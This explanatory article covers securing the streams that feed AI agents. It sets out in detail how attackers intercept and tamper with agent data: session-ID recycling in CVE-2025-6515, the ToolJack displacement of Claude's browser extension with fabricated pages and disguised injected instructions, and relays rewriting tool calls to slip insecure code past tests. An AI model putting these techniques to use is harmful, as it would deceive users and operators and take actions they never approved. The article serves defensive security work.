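# Securing the data streams that feed AI agents against interception and tampering

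## How streamed data reaches an agent and what protects it in transit

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program, called the agent runtime, gives the model data, reads the action the model has chosen, carries it out, and returns the result. Much of the data comes over a network and keeps arriving while the agent works. Protecting this data means securing it from its origin until the runtime acts on it. The methods come almost entirely from ordinary network security, which is decades older than these agents, but an agent is a less ordinary recipient because it acts on what it reads, often with nobody watching.

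Suppose an engineer tells a maintenance agent to restart a pump as soon as its pressure check is clear. The runtime requests the check from a sensor service, which returns false. The response passes through the site's gateway in front of the service, where an intruder changes false to true. The gateway then sends the altered response to the runtime over its own encrypted connection. The certificate is valid, the message parses, and the value has the right type. The model receives true and chooses the restart, which the runtime carries out. The log shows that the agent checked the pressure first and followed its instructions. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists a similar attack on agents, in which the server itself changes a safety check from true to false.

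### The loop and its inputs

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, describe the loop step by step: at step t the agent reads a context, emits an action and observes the output. Their context has five parts, among them a list of scheduled tasks. It is convenient here to count those tasks as memory, since both are files that the agent writes and later reads back, and to give the record of earlier steps a place of its own. The input at step t is then

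Iₜ = [p, Dₜ, Mₜ, Aₜ, oₜ₋₁]

where p is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Dₜ the dialogue with the user, Mₜ the memory, Aₜ the action history (a₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁), and oₜ₋₁ the latest observation, usually a tool result.

| Part of the input | Source | Does it arrive over a channel? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The runtime's own configuration | Normally not |
| Dialogue | The user's messages and the model's earlier replies | Yes, unless user and model share the runtime's machine |
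| Memory | Files from earlier sessions | Not at this step, but much of the content once did |
| Action history | Actions from model responses, results from tools | Yes, at earlier steps |
| Latest observation | A tool, a feed or another agent | Yes, unless the tool runs locally |

The table omits the next action, aₜ, because it is an output. When the model runs on a provider's servers, the action also arrives over a channel, and an attacker on that connection can change it without influencing the model.

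An altered result also affects later steps, because the runtime passes the history back to the model at each step. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the results of previous tool calls as part of the agent's context, and adds that the model does not separate instructions from data within it. If the agent saves the result to memory, it can affect later sessions too. Xu and colleagues got agents to save malicious instructions and then ran five new sessions; the rate at which the agents acted on the saved text showed no steady decline. They planted the instructions in material the agents read rather than tampering with a connection, but there is no obvious reason why a falsified result, once saved, would lose its effect any faster.

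### The channels

The simplest streaming channel is an HTTP response that the server does not finish, which is how server-sent events (SSE) work. Under WHATWG's standard, *Server-sent events*, the client makes an ordinary request and the server leaves the response open, writing lines of text whenever it has something to send. Lines that begin with "data" carry the content, and a blank line ends the event and releases it to the client. In the standard's stock ticker example, three such lines hold a symbol, a price change of +2 and a value of 10. The format has three more fields, for the event's type, its ID and the reconnection delay, and clients ignore any others. No field carries a check on the content, so anyone able to write into the stream can change the 10 to 100 and the event will still be well formed.

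The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, uses SSE in its main network transport. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the client sends each request, such as a tool call, as its own HTTP POST. The server replies with either a single JSON object or an SSE stream used only for that request. The stream may carry progress notices before the result, and it normally closes once the result is sent. To learn of changes that can occur at any time, such as the addition of a tool, the client sends a "subscriptions/listen" request, and the server keeps the response open until either side closes it.

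This arrangement dates from the revision of 28 July 2026, and much of the writing on MCP security describes its predecessor. The revision retired the opening handshake and the session ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers used the session ID to match messages to clients, and an attacker could use it to take over a session. To keep information between calls, a server now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The still older HTTP+SSE transport is being retired with a year's notice. One organisation may well be running the new arrangement, its predecessor and HTTP+SSE at the same time.

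A WebSocket connection begins with an HTTP request to switch protocols. After the switch, either side can send messages at any time over the same connection, which suits price feeds and live conversation. The protocol has no event IDs and no way to resume after a break, so the application needs its own way to identify missed messages.

In publish-subscribe systems, a publisher sends each message to a topic, such as "plant/pump4/pressure", and a broker copies it to every subscriber. Publishers and subscribers never connect to each other and can operate without any information about each other. The agent runtime's encrypted connection ends at the broker, which can usually read the messages it carries. The broker may also store messages and deliver them to clients that subscribe later.

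Providers commonly stream the model's response, often as SSE, sending fragments as the model generates them. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write a response as r = (x, c), where x is the text that the developer reads and c is the part that the agent executes, such as a tool's name and arguments. The fragments of c generally do not form a valid command until the last one arrives, so the runtime collects them all before parsing and acting on them. The text that a developer watches, x, does not determine what the agent does next. Many coding agents also reach their model through a relay, a service that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) observes that the response has therefore passed through an intermediary before it reaches the agent.

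### What is particular to streams

If a stream stops before the blank line that ends an event, an SSE client discards the event. This is sensible for garbled text, but it also lets an attacker who can only cut the connection suppress the last event. If that event corrected an earlier reading, the agent keeps using the earlier reading.

How a client recovers from a broken connection depends on the channel. A browser's SSE client waits, reconnects and sends the ID of the last event it received, so that the server can continue from there. MCP used to offer something similar, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists its removal. A broken response stream now loses the request, and the client must issue it again under a new ID. Servers must treat the break as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but the tool may already have completed the action. An attacker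 who can only break connections might therefore cause a payment to be made twice, unless the tool detects the repeated request.

The runtime checks who is at the other end when it connects, but the feed may then run for days. If the issuer revokes the certificate or the operator withdraws the publisher's permission during that time, that does not by itself cause a new check. The agent also cannot easily tell whether a silent feed has no events or someone is withholding them. MCP's designers encourage servers to send empty comment lines on quiet streams so that intermediaries don't close them. An intermediary that can read and rewrite the stream could pass those lines along and hold back the events, and the feed would look uneventful to the agent.

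Some runtimes act before a stream ends, starting a tool call as soon as its arguments are complete or trading on each price as it arrives. A single check at the end of the stream comes too late for them. Each piece needs its own check and a sequence number so that the receiver can detect gaps, and the stream needs an end marker so that the receiver can tell if it was cut short. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026), which presents a design for securing relays, defines streaming integrity as a separate goal from delivering a response faithfully.

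### Four properties, and three ways to check a message

"Secure" covers at least four different things that a channel can provide, and the pump can go wrong over each of them separately.

| Property | Meaning | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only the intended parties can read the message | A competitor reads the pressure data and learns when the plant is idle |
| Integrity | The message arrives as its producer sent it | False becomes true on the way |
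| Origin authentication | The receiver has proof of which party produced the message | An impostor's server answers in place of the sensor service |
| Freshness | The message is current and in order | This morning's genuine "true" arrives again tonight |

People often overlook replayed messages. A replayed message is unaltered and originally came from the right party, so it passes any check of integrity and origin that ignores time.

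The basic tool for integrity is the cryptographic hash, a function H that turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same message always gives the same string, and finding two different messages that give the same string is computationally infeasible. A receiver that already has the correct hash from a trusted source can therefore detect any change to the message. A hash sent along with the message mainly detects accidental errors, such as those caused by a faulty cable. Because H is public and uses no secret, an attacker who can rewrite the message can replace (m, H(m)) with (m′, H(m′)), and the receiver's check will still pass.

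A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key k, which the sender and receiver share. The sender attaches a tag, MAC(k, m), to the message m, and an attacker without k cannot compute the tag for an altered message m′. However, anyone who can verify a tag can also make one. This rarely matters between two parties, but if forty subscribers to a topic all hold the same key, any of them can impersonate the publisher.

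The producer creates a digital signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Under the usual standard of security, which Xie and colleagues adopt, even an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of their own choosing must have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new one. Signatures take more computation than MACs, and the receiver still needs a reliable way to confirm whose public key it has.

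*RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), the internet standard for signing HTTP messages, provides no direct way to sign a message's content, so the sender puts a hash of the content into a header field and signs that field. If a deployment signs the other headers but omits this one, the signature is valid but the body is unprotected. The standard also defines creation and expiry times for a signature, which limit how long an attacker can replay a message but do not prevent replay within that period.

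### Hop by hop and end to end

Nearly all the channels above normally run inside Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https addresses. Within one connection, TLS encrypts every record and attaches a check that depends on a secret key and the record's position in the sequence. The server's certificate ties the connection to a domain name. An outsider on the network can see that data is flowing and can interrupt it, but cannot read it, change it or insert an old record.

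The gateway in the pump example is no outsider, however. The path has two connections, each with its own key:

1. The sensor service encrypts m = "false" under k₁, which it shares with the gateway.
2. The gateway decrypts the record, finds its check correct, and now holds m in the clear.
3. The intruder replaces m with m′ = "true", and the gateway encrypts m′ under k₂, which it shares with the runtime.
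4. The runtime decrypts the record and finds its check correct.

Both checks were correct, because nobody altered the data on either hop. The data was changed between the hops, where TLS does not apply, and nothing the runtime received under k₂ depends on a secret held by the sensor service. One reason Backman and colleagues give for signing messages is that TLS covers a single connection, and the path may consist of several, for instance where a gateway or an inspection appliance decrypts the traffic.

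Luo and colleagues describe the same gap for model responses. On a direct connection, the runtime can assume that the model produced each command, because no one else is on the path. When a relay sits in between, the runtime still executes commands without checking that the model produced them, so any correctly formed command runs as though the model had issued it. The relay doesn't have to break any encryption, because the user gave it access.

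End-to-end protection closes the gap by making the check depend on the producer. If the sensor service signs its reading with a private key that the gateway lacks, and the runtime requires a valid signature, the runtime rejects m′. The gateway can still read, delay or drop the reading. Hiding the content would also take end-to-end encryption, which can prevent the intermediary from doing its job because, as Luo and colleagues note, a relay needs some fields in plain text to route the request.

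Honest intermediaries alter messages too. HTTP allows them to reorder header fields, add their own and convert between protocol versions. A signature over the raw bytes would fail verification after any of these changes, so signing schemes have to specify which parts of a message they cover. MCP is designed to work with intermediaries. Clients copy the method and the tool's name into headers so that gateways can route requests without opening the body, and servers specify whether shared intermediaries may cache certain results and for how long. The specification calls that lifetime a "freshness hint". It reduces traffic but doesn't protect against replay.

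A signature proves where a reading came from, but not that the reading is correct. A broken sensor or a server that an attacker has taken over can still sign wrong values.

### Planted content is a different attack

Much of the research on attacking agents concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in a web page, email or document for an agent to read, without touching the channel. In *SoK*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this attacker a "man-in-the-environment", in contrast to a man-in-the-middle, who compromises the channel. A poisoned page reaches the agent exactly as the website served it, so it correctly passes every check in this section.

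An attacker who plants an instruction needs the agent to come across it and the model to obey it. Xu and colleagues tested 35 tasks in which the attack had to work within the same session. The attack success rate (the share of runs in which the attacker reached the goal) ranged from 22.9% with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 60.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few tasks the margins of error are wide, but the choice of model plainly matters. An on-path attacker, who can alter messages in transit, can insert the same instruction but doesn't have to. Changing false to true works as long as the model trusts the data it receives, and changing c in the model's response bypasses the model's judgment altogether. These attacks require access to the path, however, whereas anyone can plant an instruction on a web page.

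Defences against planted content can therefore work well and still leave the channel unprotected. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) traces each argument of a tool call back to its source and blocks calls that depart from the agent's normal pattern. On two standard test suites, it blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let about 95% of legitimate runs proceed. But Sequeira and Iqbal assume that all retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering, and they exclude man-in-the-middle attacks and DNS spoofing (false answers about which machine a name belongs to) from their threat model. The design relies on this assumption because it treats some tools, such as the one that fetches the user's own contacts, as trusted sources. If an attacker rewrites the contact list on its way to the agent, the system labels the forged address as trusted.

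## Mapping the data path and finding where it can be entered

The pump example had one source and one gateway. Most agents read from several sources, each with its own intermediaries, and whoever answers for the agent may have chosen only a few of them. It makes sense to draw the whole path before deciding what to encrypt or sign:

1. List every source of data. The parts of the model's input (dialogue, memory, action history, latest observation) serve as a checklist, and the model's response belongs on the list too.
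2. Trace each message from its producer to the model's input, and each response from the model back to the runtime.
3. Mark every point where something decrypts the message, holds it in a buffer, changes its format or decides where it goes next.
4. Record who controls each point, including anyone with a credential that lets them write to it.

The four operations in step 3 matter for different reasons. Decryption exposes the plaintext. A buffer may accept messages from several senders, so an attacker can add one without interfering with anyone else's connection. Reformatting can invalidate a signature. Routing determines which program answers a request, so an attacker who can influence it doesn't need to alter the real answer.

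Configuration files and vendor diagrams are a sensible place to start, but they can be incomplete. *How we hijacked a browser through Claude's Chrome extension* (Hand, 2026) describes a named pipe, a channel between programs on one Windows machine, that led to the browser extension of Anthropic's assistant Claude. The pipe's protocol was undocumented, and the pipe turned up only during a review of the channels open on the workstation. Step 1 should therefore include checking which connections, sockets and pipes exist while the agent is working.

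A source may also look local when it isn't. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes MCP's stdio transport, in which the client starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Those messages don't cross a network, but the server may fetch its data from a remote database, in which case the trace has to continue to that database.

### A worked map

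Suppose the maintenance agent runs on an engineer's workstation. Besides requesting the pressure check, it subscribes to the pump's pressure topic, looks up the pump's service history on a contractor's MCP server, and reads the manufacturer's manual in the engineer's browser through an extension. It reaches its model through a relay.

| Data | Path to the runtime | Operations on the way | Who controls the points |
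|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure check | Sensor service, site gateway | The gateway decrypts, routes and re-encrypts | The plant's network team |
| Pressure readings | Sensor, broker | The broker decrypts, stores and copies | The automation team, and every account that may publish to the topic |
| Service history | Contractor's database, MCP server, event queue | The server reformats the records and the queue buffers them | The contractor, its hosting company, and anyone who can write to the queue |
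| Pump manual | Manufacturer's website, browser, extension, bridge service | The browser decrypts, the extension extracts the text, the bridge routes it | The engineer's account, and the bridge's operator |
| Model response | Provider, relay | The relay decrypts, may reformat, and re-encrypts | The relay's operator |

The plant's staff control the intermediaries in only two of the five rows. The path for the pump manual is the longest, although the engineer would probably call the manual "a web page". The website's encryption ends in the browser, and two more programs handle the text before the runtime receives it.

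The contractor's queue is easy to overlook because it sits behind the server, where it isn't visible from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can use such a queue. A large service may run several copies of its server that share a queue, in which each event carries a session ID. An attacker who has stolen or guessed a client's session ID sends an event with that ID to one copy, which puts it in the queue. Another copy, which holds the client's connection, polls the queue and delivers the event to the client.

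MCP's July 2026 revision adds more points to mark on the data path. Model Context Protocol (2026) permits shared caches for results marked "public", such as a list of tools, so one altered copy could reach every agent that requests it before it expires. Gateways may also use the new headers to route requests and to decide whether to allow them. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, of the network company Akamai, warn in *The New MCP Specification* that an attacker can name one tool in the header and another in the body. If the gateway checks the header and the server acts on the body, the request gets past the gateway's rules. They add that developers can have tool arguments copied into headers, where every proxy and logging system on the way can read them.

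### What each position allows

Once the map is complete, the next step is to work out what someone could do from each point on it. The breakdown below covers six kinds of position, with the network position split in two because what someone can do there depends heavily on whether TLS is working.

| Position | Read | Modify | Drop | Delay | Replay | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, with TLS missing or certificates unchecked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
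| Network, with TLS working | Only sizes and timing | No | Only by cutting the stream | Yes | No | No |
| Session (knows a client's session ID) | On some servers | No | Sometimes, by displacing a response | No | Only if it can read | Yes |
| Relay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local process under the user's account | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Shared topic (may publish to it) | If it may also subscribe | No | No | No | If it may also subscribe | Yes |
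| Compromised server | Requests sent to it | Its own results | Its own results | Its own results | Its own results | Within its own responses |

The network rows follow the internet's usual threat model. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, tell protocol designers to assume that the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and can read, remove, change and forge messages. An attacker can also replay a message without understanding it. For example, if the protocol doesn't prevent replay, an attacker who records an encrypted order to trade a stock can send it again and cause a second trade.

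TLS prevents most of this when it works. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists the common failures: servers that accept plain HTTP, clients that accept any certificate, clients configured to use an insecure proxy, and attackers who force a connection down from HTTPS to HTTP. In one of its scenarios, the attacker has a valid certificate for their own domain, and the attack succeeds because the client doesn't check that the certificate belongs to the intended server. The map should therefore record not only whether a connection uses TLS, but also whether the client verifies the certificate and the name on it.

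Rescorla and Korver point out that an attacker's machine outside the data path can send forged messages even though it cannot see the replies, which they call a blind attack. *A taxonomy of eavesdropping attacks* (Richardson and Hoyland, 2022), an expired draft for the internet's standards body, describes an intermediate case in which the attacker receives a copy of the traffic, for example from the monitoring port of a network switch. This attacker cannot drop or change the original message, but can send a forgery that may arrive first, and the receiver may be unable to tell the two apart. If the receiver keeps the first answer and discards the second, inserting a message is nearly as effective as modifying one.

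An account that may publish to a shared topic has a similar advantage. It can't alter the true pressure readings, but if the agent acts on the latest value, the account can mislead it by sending a false reading just after each true one. A later section covers the same position on a robot's sensor feed. The broker and the API router between the agent and its model are both relays, with all six powers over what they carry. The next section covers malicious routers.

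Unlike the others, a compromised server produces the data itself, so certificates and signatures do not expose it. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) models an attacker who controls one MCP server, either by taking over a legitimate server after its approval, by presenting a malicious server as a useful one, or by silently updating an approved server with hidden logic. The server behaves honestly for N steps and then starts to falsify results. If N = 0, it is malicious from the start, and a test before approval might catch it. With any larger N, such a test can cover only the honest phase. In this model, the attacker can act only through the server's own responses. In the example, the contractor's server, if compromised, could invent a service history for the pump but could not change the pressure reading. It could still write something in the history that persuades the model to disregard the reading.

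### CVE-2025-6515: recycled session IDs

The session row of the table is the least intuitive because an attacker can put messages into a victim's connection without having access to it. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) documents a case in oatpp-mcp, an add-on for the C++ web framework Oat++ that lets developers offer an application's functions as MCP tools.

The affected feature uses MCP's old HTTP+SSE transport. A client opens a stream with a GET request, and the server replies with an address that contains the session ID. The client posts its commands to that address in separate requests, and the server sends the results over the open stream. Only the session ID links a command to the stream that will carry its result.

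For the ID, oatpp-mcp used the location in memory of the object that represented the session. Two sessions can't occupy the same location at once, so the IDs of live sessions never clash, and a developer might well take them for unique. But when a session ends, the program frees the memory, and common memory allocators often give a freed address to the next object that needs one. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

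1. The attacker opens many sessions in quick succession, records their IDs and closes them.
2. A legitimate client connects. The server places the new session at one of the freed addresses, so the client's ID is already on the attacker's list.
3. The attacker posts requests to the IDs on the list, and the server processes them as though the client had sent them.
4. The server sends the responses down the client's open stream, along with the responses to the client's own requests.

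TLS does not prevent any of this, because the attacker connects to the server normally and the server itself encrypts the unwanted response for the victim's connection.

Most clients make one more check, accepting a response only if it carries the number of an event they are expecting. But they commonly number events 1, 2, 3 and so on, so an attacker who doesn't know which number the client is waiting for can send a batch of requests that covers all the low ones. If the client is waiting for response 7, it accepts the forged response 7 and is no longer waiting when the genuine one arrives. A long random number would be much harder to guess. The attack is blind in Rescorla and Korver's sense, and it resembles an old one they cite, in which the attacker guessed the sequence numbers of a network connection.

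JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that returned names of Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package while the attacker sent the server many requests under previously used session IDs, asking for a different, malicious package. Claude presented the attacker's package to the user and dropped the response to the user's own request. A developer who installed the malicious package would have run the attacker's code, though the demonstration stopped at the recommendation.

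The server writes the response in this case, so the attacker can choose only among responses that the server will produce on request. A server that recommends packages, or returns text that other people have submitted, gives the attacker many options. A server that returns pump pressures gives fewer, but the attacker could still request pump 2's reading and have it delivered to an agent that is waiting for pump 4's.

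The attack works only if the application runs oatpp-mcp with its SSE transport, the attacker can reach the server over the network, and a client receives a recycled address while the attacker is sending. Consistent with these conditions, the severity record reproduced in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025) rates the attack complexity as high and gives the flaw a score of 6.8 out of 10. It rates the effect on confidentiality as none and the effects on integrity and availability as high, which fits an attacker who can insert and displace messages but can't read them. EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days, stood at only 0.4% on 23 September 2026, according to GCVE (2025). Users of the add-on have no easy remedy. JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) lists every version as affected and supplies no mitigation, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-42788*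 has no information about a fixed version.

JFrog says the recycled ID breaches MCP's requirement that session IDs be unique and cryptographically secure. However, the June 2025 transport rules state only that the ID "SHOULD" have these properties, which in standards language permits exceptions. *Security Best Practices* requires secure, unpredictable IDs, but a team that read only the transport rules could have underestimated the ID's importance.

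On other servers, an attacker can use a stolen session ID to read an agent's data. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-33946* records that MCP's official Ruby software kept only one stream for each session ID, so an attacker who presented a stolen ID could take over the victim's stream and receive its data as it arrived. Version 0.9.2 contains a patch, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33946 Detail*. The Oat++ flaw, by contrast, could let an attacker mislead the agent.

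The 2026 revision of MCP removes the session ID, which eliminates this form of the attack. Zavodchik and colleagues, writing shortly before the release, expected part of the risk to return in the handles that replaced it and in the state objects that clients send back. If a server issues predictable handles, or fails to check a state object for changes, an attacker could take over another user's task or read its data. The specification tells developers to verify state objects but lets them choose the method. The session ID travelled in a header that the model never needed to read, whereas the model passes the handle as an argument. Model Context Protocol presents this as an advantage, but it also lets any relay between the agent and its model read the handle. The section on authentication covers how to generate identifiers and tie them to a user.

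### ToolJack: answering in place of the browser

The other case starts on the user's own machine. *ToolJack* (2026), by Jeremy McHugh of the security company Preamble, concerns the desktop version of Claude and the Chrome extension it uses to read and operate the browser. Even when both programs run on the same computer, they communicate through a relay on the internet, which Preamble calls the bridge. Each holds a WebSocket connection to it. To find out which tabs are open, Claude sends a tool call to the bridge, which passes it to the extension, and the answer returns the same way.

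The attack begins as ordinary credential theft and requires a program already running under the user's account. From there, McHugh obtained the user's session credential on both macOS and Windows without administrator rights or a prompt visible to the user. He then exchanged the credential for a token that the bridge accepts.

The next step depended on how the bridge chose a recipient for each call. It checked which user was connecting but not which device, and it picked among the connected devices by their behaviour instead of by a cryptographic identity. This let McHugh's program displace the real extension and receive Claude's calls, without altering any of the extension's messages. The results carried no signature or other proof of origin, so Claude could not tell that they came from a different program.

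In one test, the user had four tabs open, but Claude reported two, both invented by McHugh. When Claude requested their text, his program returned fabricated content under the names of well-known sites. The attacker could also open blank tabs on the user's machine without triggering a consent request. These tabs looked empty to the user, but Claude received full pages for them. The user saw a normal browser and a fluent summary, with no sign that the two didn't match.

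McHugh then tried to get from false information to harmful action by placing instructions in the fabricated pages. He refined them over 14 variants, of which he describes three stages:

| Stage | How the instructions appeared | Claude's response |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | An openly labelled block of orders for AI assistants | Refused, summarised the rest of the page and warned the user |
| Hidden | The same orders, concealed from human readers by three styling tricks | Found all three and refused |
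| Disguised | No openly malicious wording, with the data collection presented as routine site administration | Flagged the combination of tool use, data collection and concealment |

According to Preamble, Claude rejected every attempt to make it run commands on the machine, over dozens of iterations. It noticed instructions aimed at AI systems, text that did not fit the site it supposedly came from, and strings that looked like credentials. In some cases it checked a claim against a web search before acting on it. Unlike the other checks, the search used a source outside the channel that the attacker controlled.

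Claude's summaries, recommendations and analyses still repeated the false information on the invented pages. Preamble lists company earnings, product announcements and technical documentation among the things an attacker could fabricate. An invented earnings figure contains no instruction for the model to detect. If an agent's job is to report, or to recommend something that a person then does, the attacker has succeeded once the agent repeats the false information.

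The refusals are encouraging but should carry little weight in a design. McHugh tested one product on three devices of his own, and he cautions that a limited set of payloads cannot show that every payload would fail. The three stages he describes all ask Claude to gather data and send it out, so his account gives little detail about the attempts to run commands.

### Whether the local machine is in scope

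According to Preamble, Anthropic's security team praised the research and classified it as informative, meaning that it did not consider the finding a vulnerability to fix. A program running under the user's account can already record keystrokes, take screenshots, read files and steal credentials, so the team thought the bridge gave it no new capability. Anthropic does not expect Claude Desktop to defend the boundary between two programs run by the same user. It closed Hand's report on the same grounds, because the attack required code already running on the machine.

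This position has good precedent. Rescorla and Korver assume in their threat model that the machines at both ends have not been compromised, and they call it extraordinarily difficult to protect a protocol when one of them has. Hand's findings also illustrate the reasoning. The pipe let any program running as the user operate the browser, limited only by a permission prompt for each new website. But the extension kept the user's approvals in an unsigned file, and the same program could add its own approvals there. A stronger check on the pipe alone would have left that file open to tampering.

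McHugh calls the classification reasonable and in line with industry norms, but says it leaves out what is new. Unlike conventional malware, which takes data from the user, this attack changes what a trusted assistant tells the user, and the result is hard to notice or trace. He also expects attackers to need local access less as more agents operate browsers and desktops remotely, so that a stolen cloud credential might one day be enough. His tests do not address this prediction.

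His case is stronger on a point he makes in passing. Because the bridge authenticated users and not devices, a token stolen from one computer could control the Chrome extension on any other device signed in to the same account. Anthropic's argument holds for the computer the token was stolen from, where the attacker could do as much by other means, but it doesn't obviously hold for the other devices, where the attacker has no program running. Binding tokens to devices, which a later section covers, would address the risk to those other devices without trying to defend one program against another.

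For someone mapping the data path, the vendor's scope mainly determines who has to deal with the risk. If the vendor does not defend the boundary between programs under one account, the operator can still control what else runs under that account, or give the agent its own account or machine. The row for the pump manual should list every device on which the engineer is signed in, including the laptop at home, instead of just "the engineer's account".

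## Checking the relays between an agent and its model

The relay is one row in the maintenance agent's map, but data from all the other rows passes through it because the runtime sends the model's whole input at every step.

### Why people use relays

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* lists the usual reasons developers use these routers: one place to manage keys, lower costs, a fallback when a provider fails, and a single endpoint that hides the differences between models. Luo and colleagues add that some users want to get around regional restrictions. They call the arrangement "bring your own key" because users replace the agent's default key and address with ones they choose.

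Most agents can use a relay. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a commercial relay, Luo and colleagues found 25 interactive agents and chat programs to which a custom endpoint could apply, and 23 accepted either a custom endpoint or the user's own credentials. That is 92%, although the abstract gives roughly 88%. The survey does not measure how many people use relays, and a relay's own ranking is bound to favour applications that work with relays.

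The user lets the relay decrypt the traffic so that it can route requests. The user hasn't agreed to let the relay change the traffic, but with TLS, a relay that can decrypt the traffic can also change it. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, so the runtime can't verify that a response is unaltered.

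### The part of a response that runs

Suppose the pressure check returns false and the model decides to wait, but the relay alters the model's response on the way to the runtime.

| Part of the response | What the model sent | What the runtime received |
|---|---|---|
| Text, x | "The check isn't clear, so I'm leaving pump 4 off." | The same |
| Executable fields, c | write_log(pump 4, "waiting") | restart_pump(pump 4) |

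The relay changed only the fields, so the engineer reads a sensible sentence and the pump starts. If the relay had changed only the sentence, the engineer would have read something false, but the pump would have stayed off.

In Luo and colleagues' account, c consists of the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the finish reason, which indicates to the runtime why the model stopped. A relay can change an argument, substitute another tool or add a call, so there is no protection even when the model refuses a request. Some agents also run code extracted from the free text, and for them c includes that code.

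Luo and colleagues write exec(c) for carrying out the fields, and auth_S(c) = 1 if the model S really produced them. A safe runtime would compute exec(c) only when auth_S(c) = 1. Current runtimes skip that check. The relay's operator succeeds when

exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

where r′ is the altered response, c′ is its executable part, and view(·) is everything the developer inspects afterwards. In the pump example, the second condition fails as soon as someone looks at the pump. It is easier to meet in software, where a harmful edit can look much like a harmless one.

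### How many routers misbehave

Liu and colleagues conducted what they describe as the first systematic study of malicious routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers from Shopify-hosted shops and from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They checked the responses for malicious code and also used bait, which consisted of credentials for Amazon's cloud service AWS and the private key to some ether, a cryptocurrency. Security researchers call such planted credentials canaries. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so any use shows that someone has found it.

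Of the 428 routers, nine (2.1%) injected malicious code, one of them paid and eight free. Two routers used triggers to evade detection; one technique Liu and colleagues define is to deliver the attack only under certain conditions. Seventeen routers (4.0%) touched the AWS credentials, and one took ether with the planted key.

Liu and colleagues did not choose the routers at random, and a company would not normally use their sources to find its internal gateway or sign a contract with a large commercial relay. These percentages therefore don't show how common malicious relays are in general, or what share of agent traffic passes through one. They also don't show whether paid routers are malicious more or less often than free ones. One case among the 28 paid routers is 3.6%, but even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 18%, and the 2.0% found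 among the free routers is well within that range.

Within the sample, though, the counts are probably too low. A router that waits for a particular condition may behave well during a test, and an operator who copies source code or saves a stolen password for later won't use the bait while the test is running. The AWS result shows that someone used the credentials, but not who. It could have been the operator, an intruder on the operator's machines, or another service that receives the router's traffic, though in each case the user has lost the credentials.

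Even an honest router operator can put customers at serious risk by forwarding their requests to a badly secured relay. Whoever controls that relay gets the same access as the operator, and customers know only about the router they signed up with. Liu and colleagues ran two further studies of how this can happen. In one, a leaked OpenAI key was used to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens (the units of text that models process) and more than seven sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the other, weakly configured decoys drew 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. The researchers also saw 401 sessions already running in "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking for approval, so an altered command could have run before anyone saw it.

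### Passing tests and a hidden flaw

Luo and colleagues studied how much damage a hostile relay could do to a working coding agent. They ran their own isolated copy of new-api, a popular open-source relay, and tested it with three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight models, which anyone can download (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). The tests involved no real users, so they show what a relay can do but not whether any commercial relay has done it.

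The main experiment used bugs in Django, a web framework, from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems. The agent had to fix each bug so that the public tests passed. The researchers added a hidden check for a particular kind of vulnerability, such as a way around a login. The relay rewrote one executable field to put an insecure edit into the agent's patch. Twelve of the 18 bugs suited the method, which gave 60 instances across the five models. The researchers repeated the experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems, using 100 per model.

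| Condition | Django: public tests passed | Django: hidden check failed | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: hidden check failed, among solutions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay rewrites the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Relay rewrites the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

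In the Django results, the hidden check failed in 69.0% of instances and the public tests passed in 51.7%. These were not always the same instances, so the share in which both happened is between 20.7% and 51.7%. The sample is also small, with a confidence interval of 57.6% to 77.4% on the 69.0%, and all the bugs come from one project.

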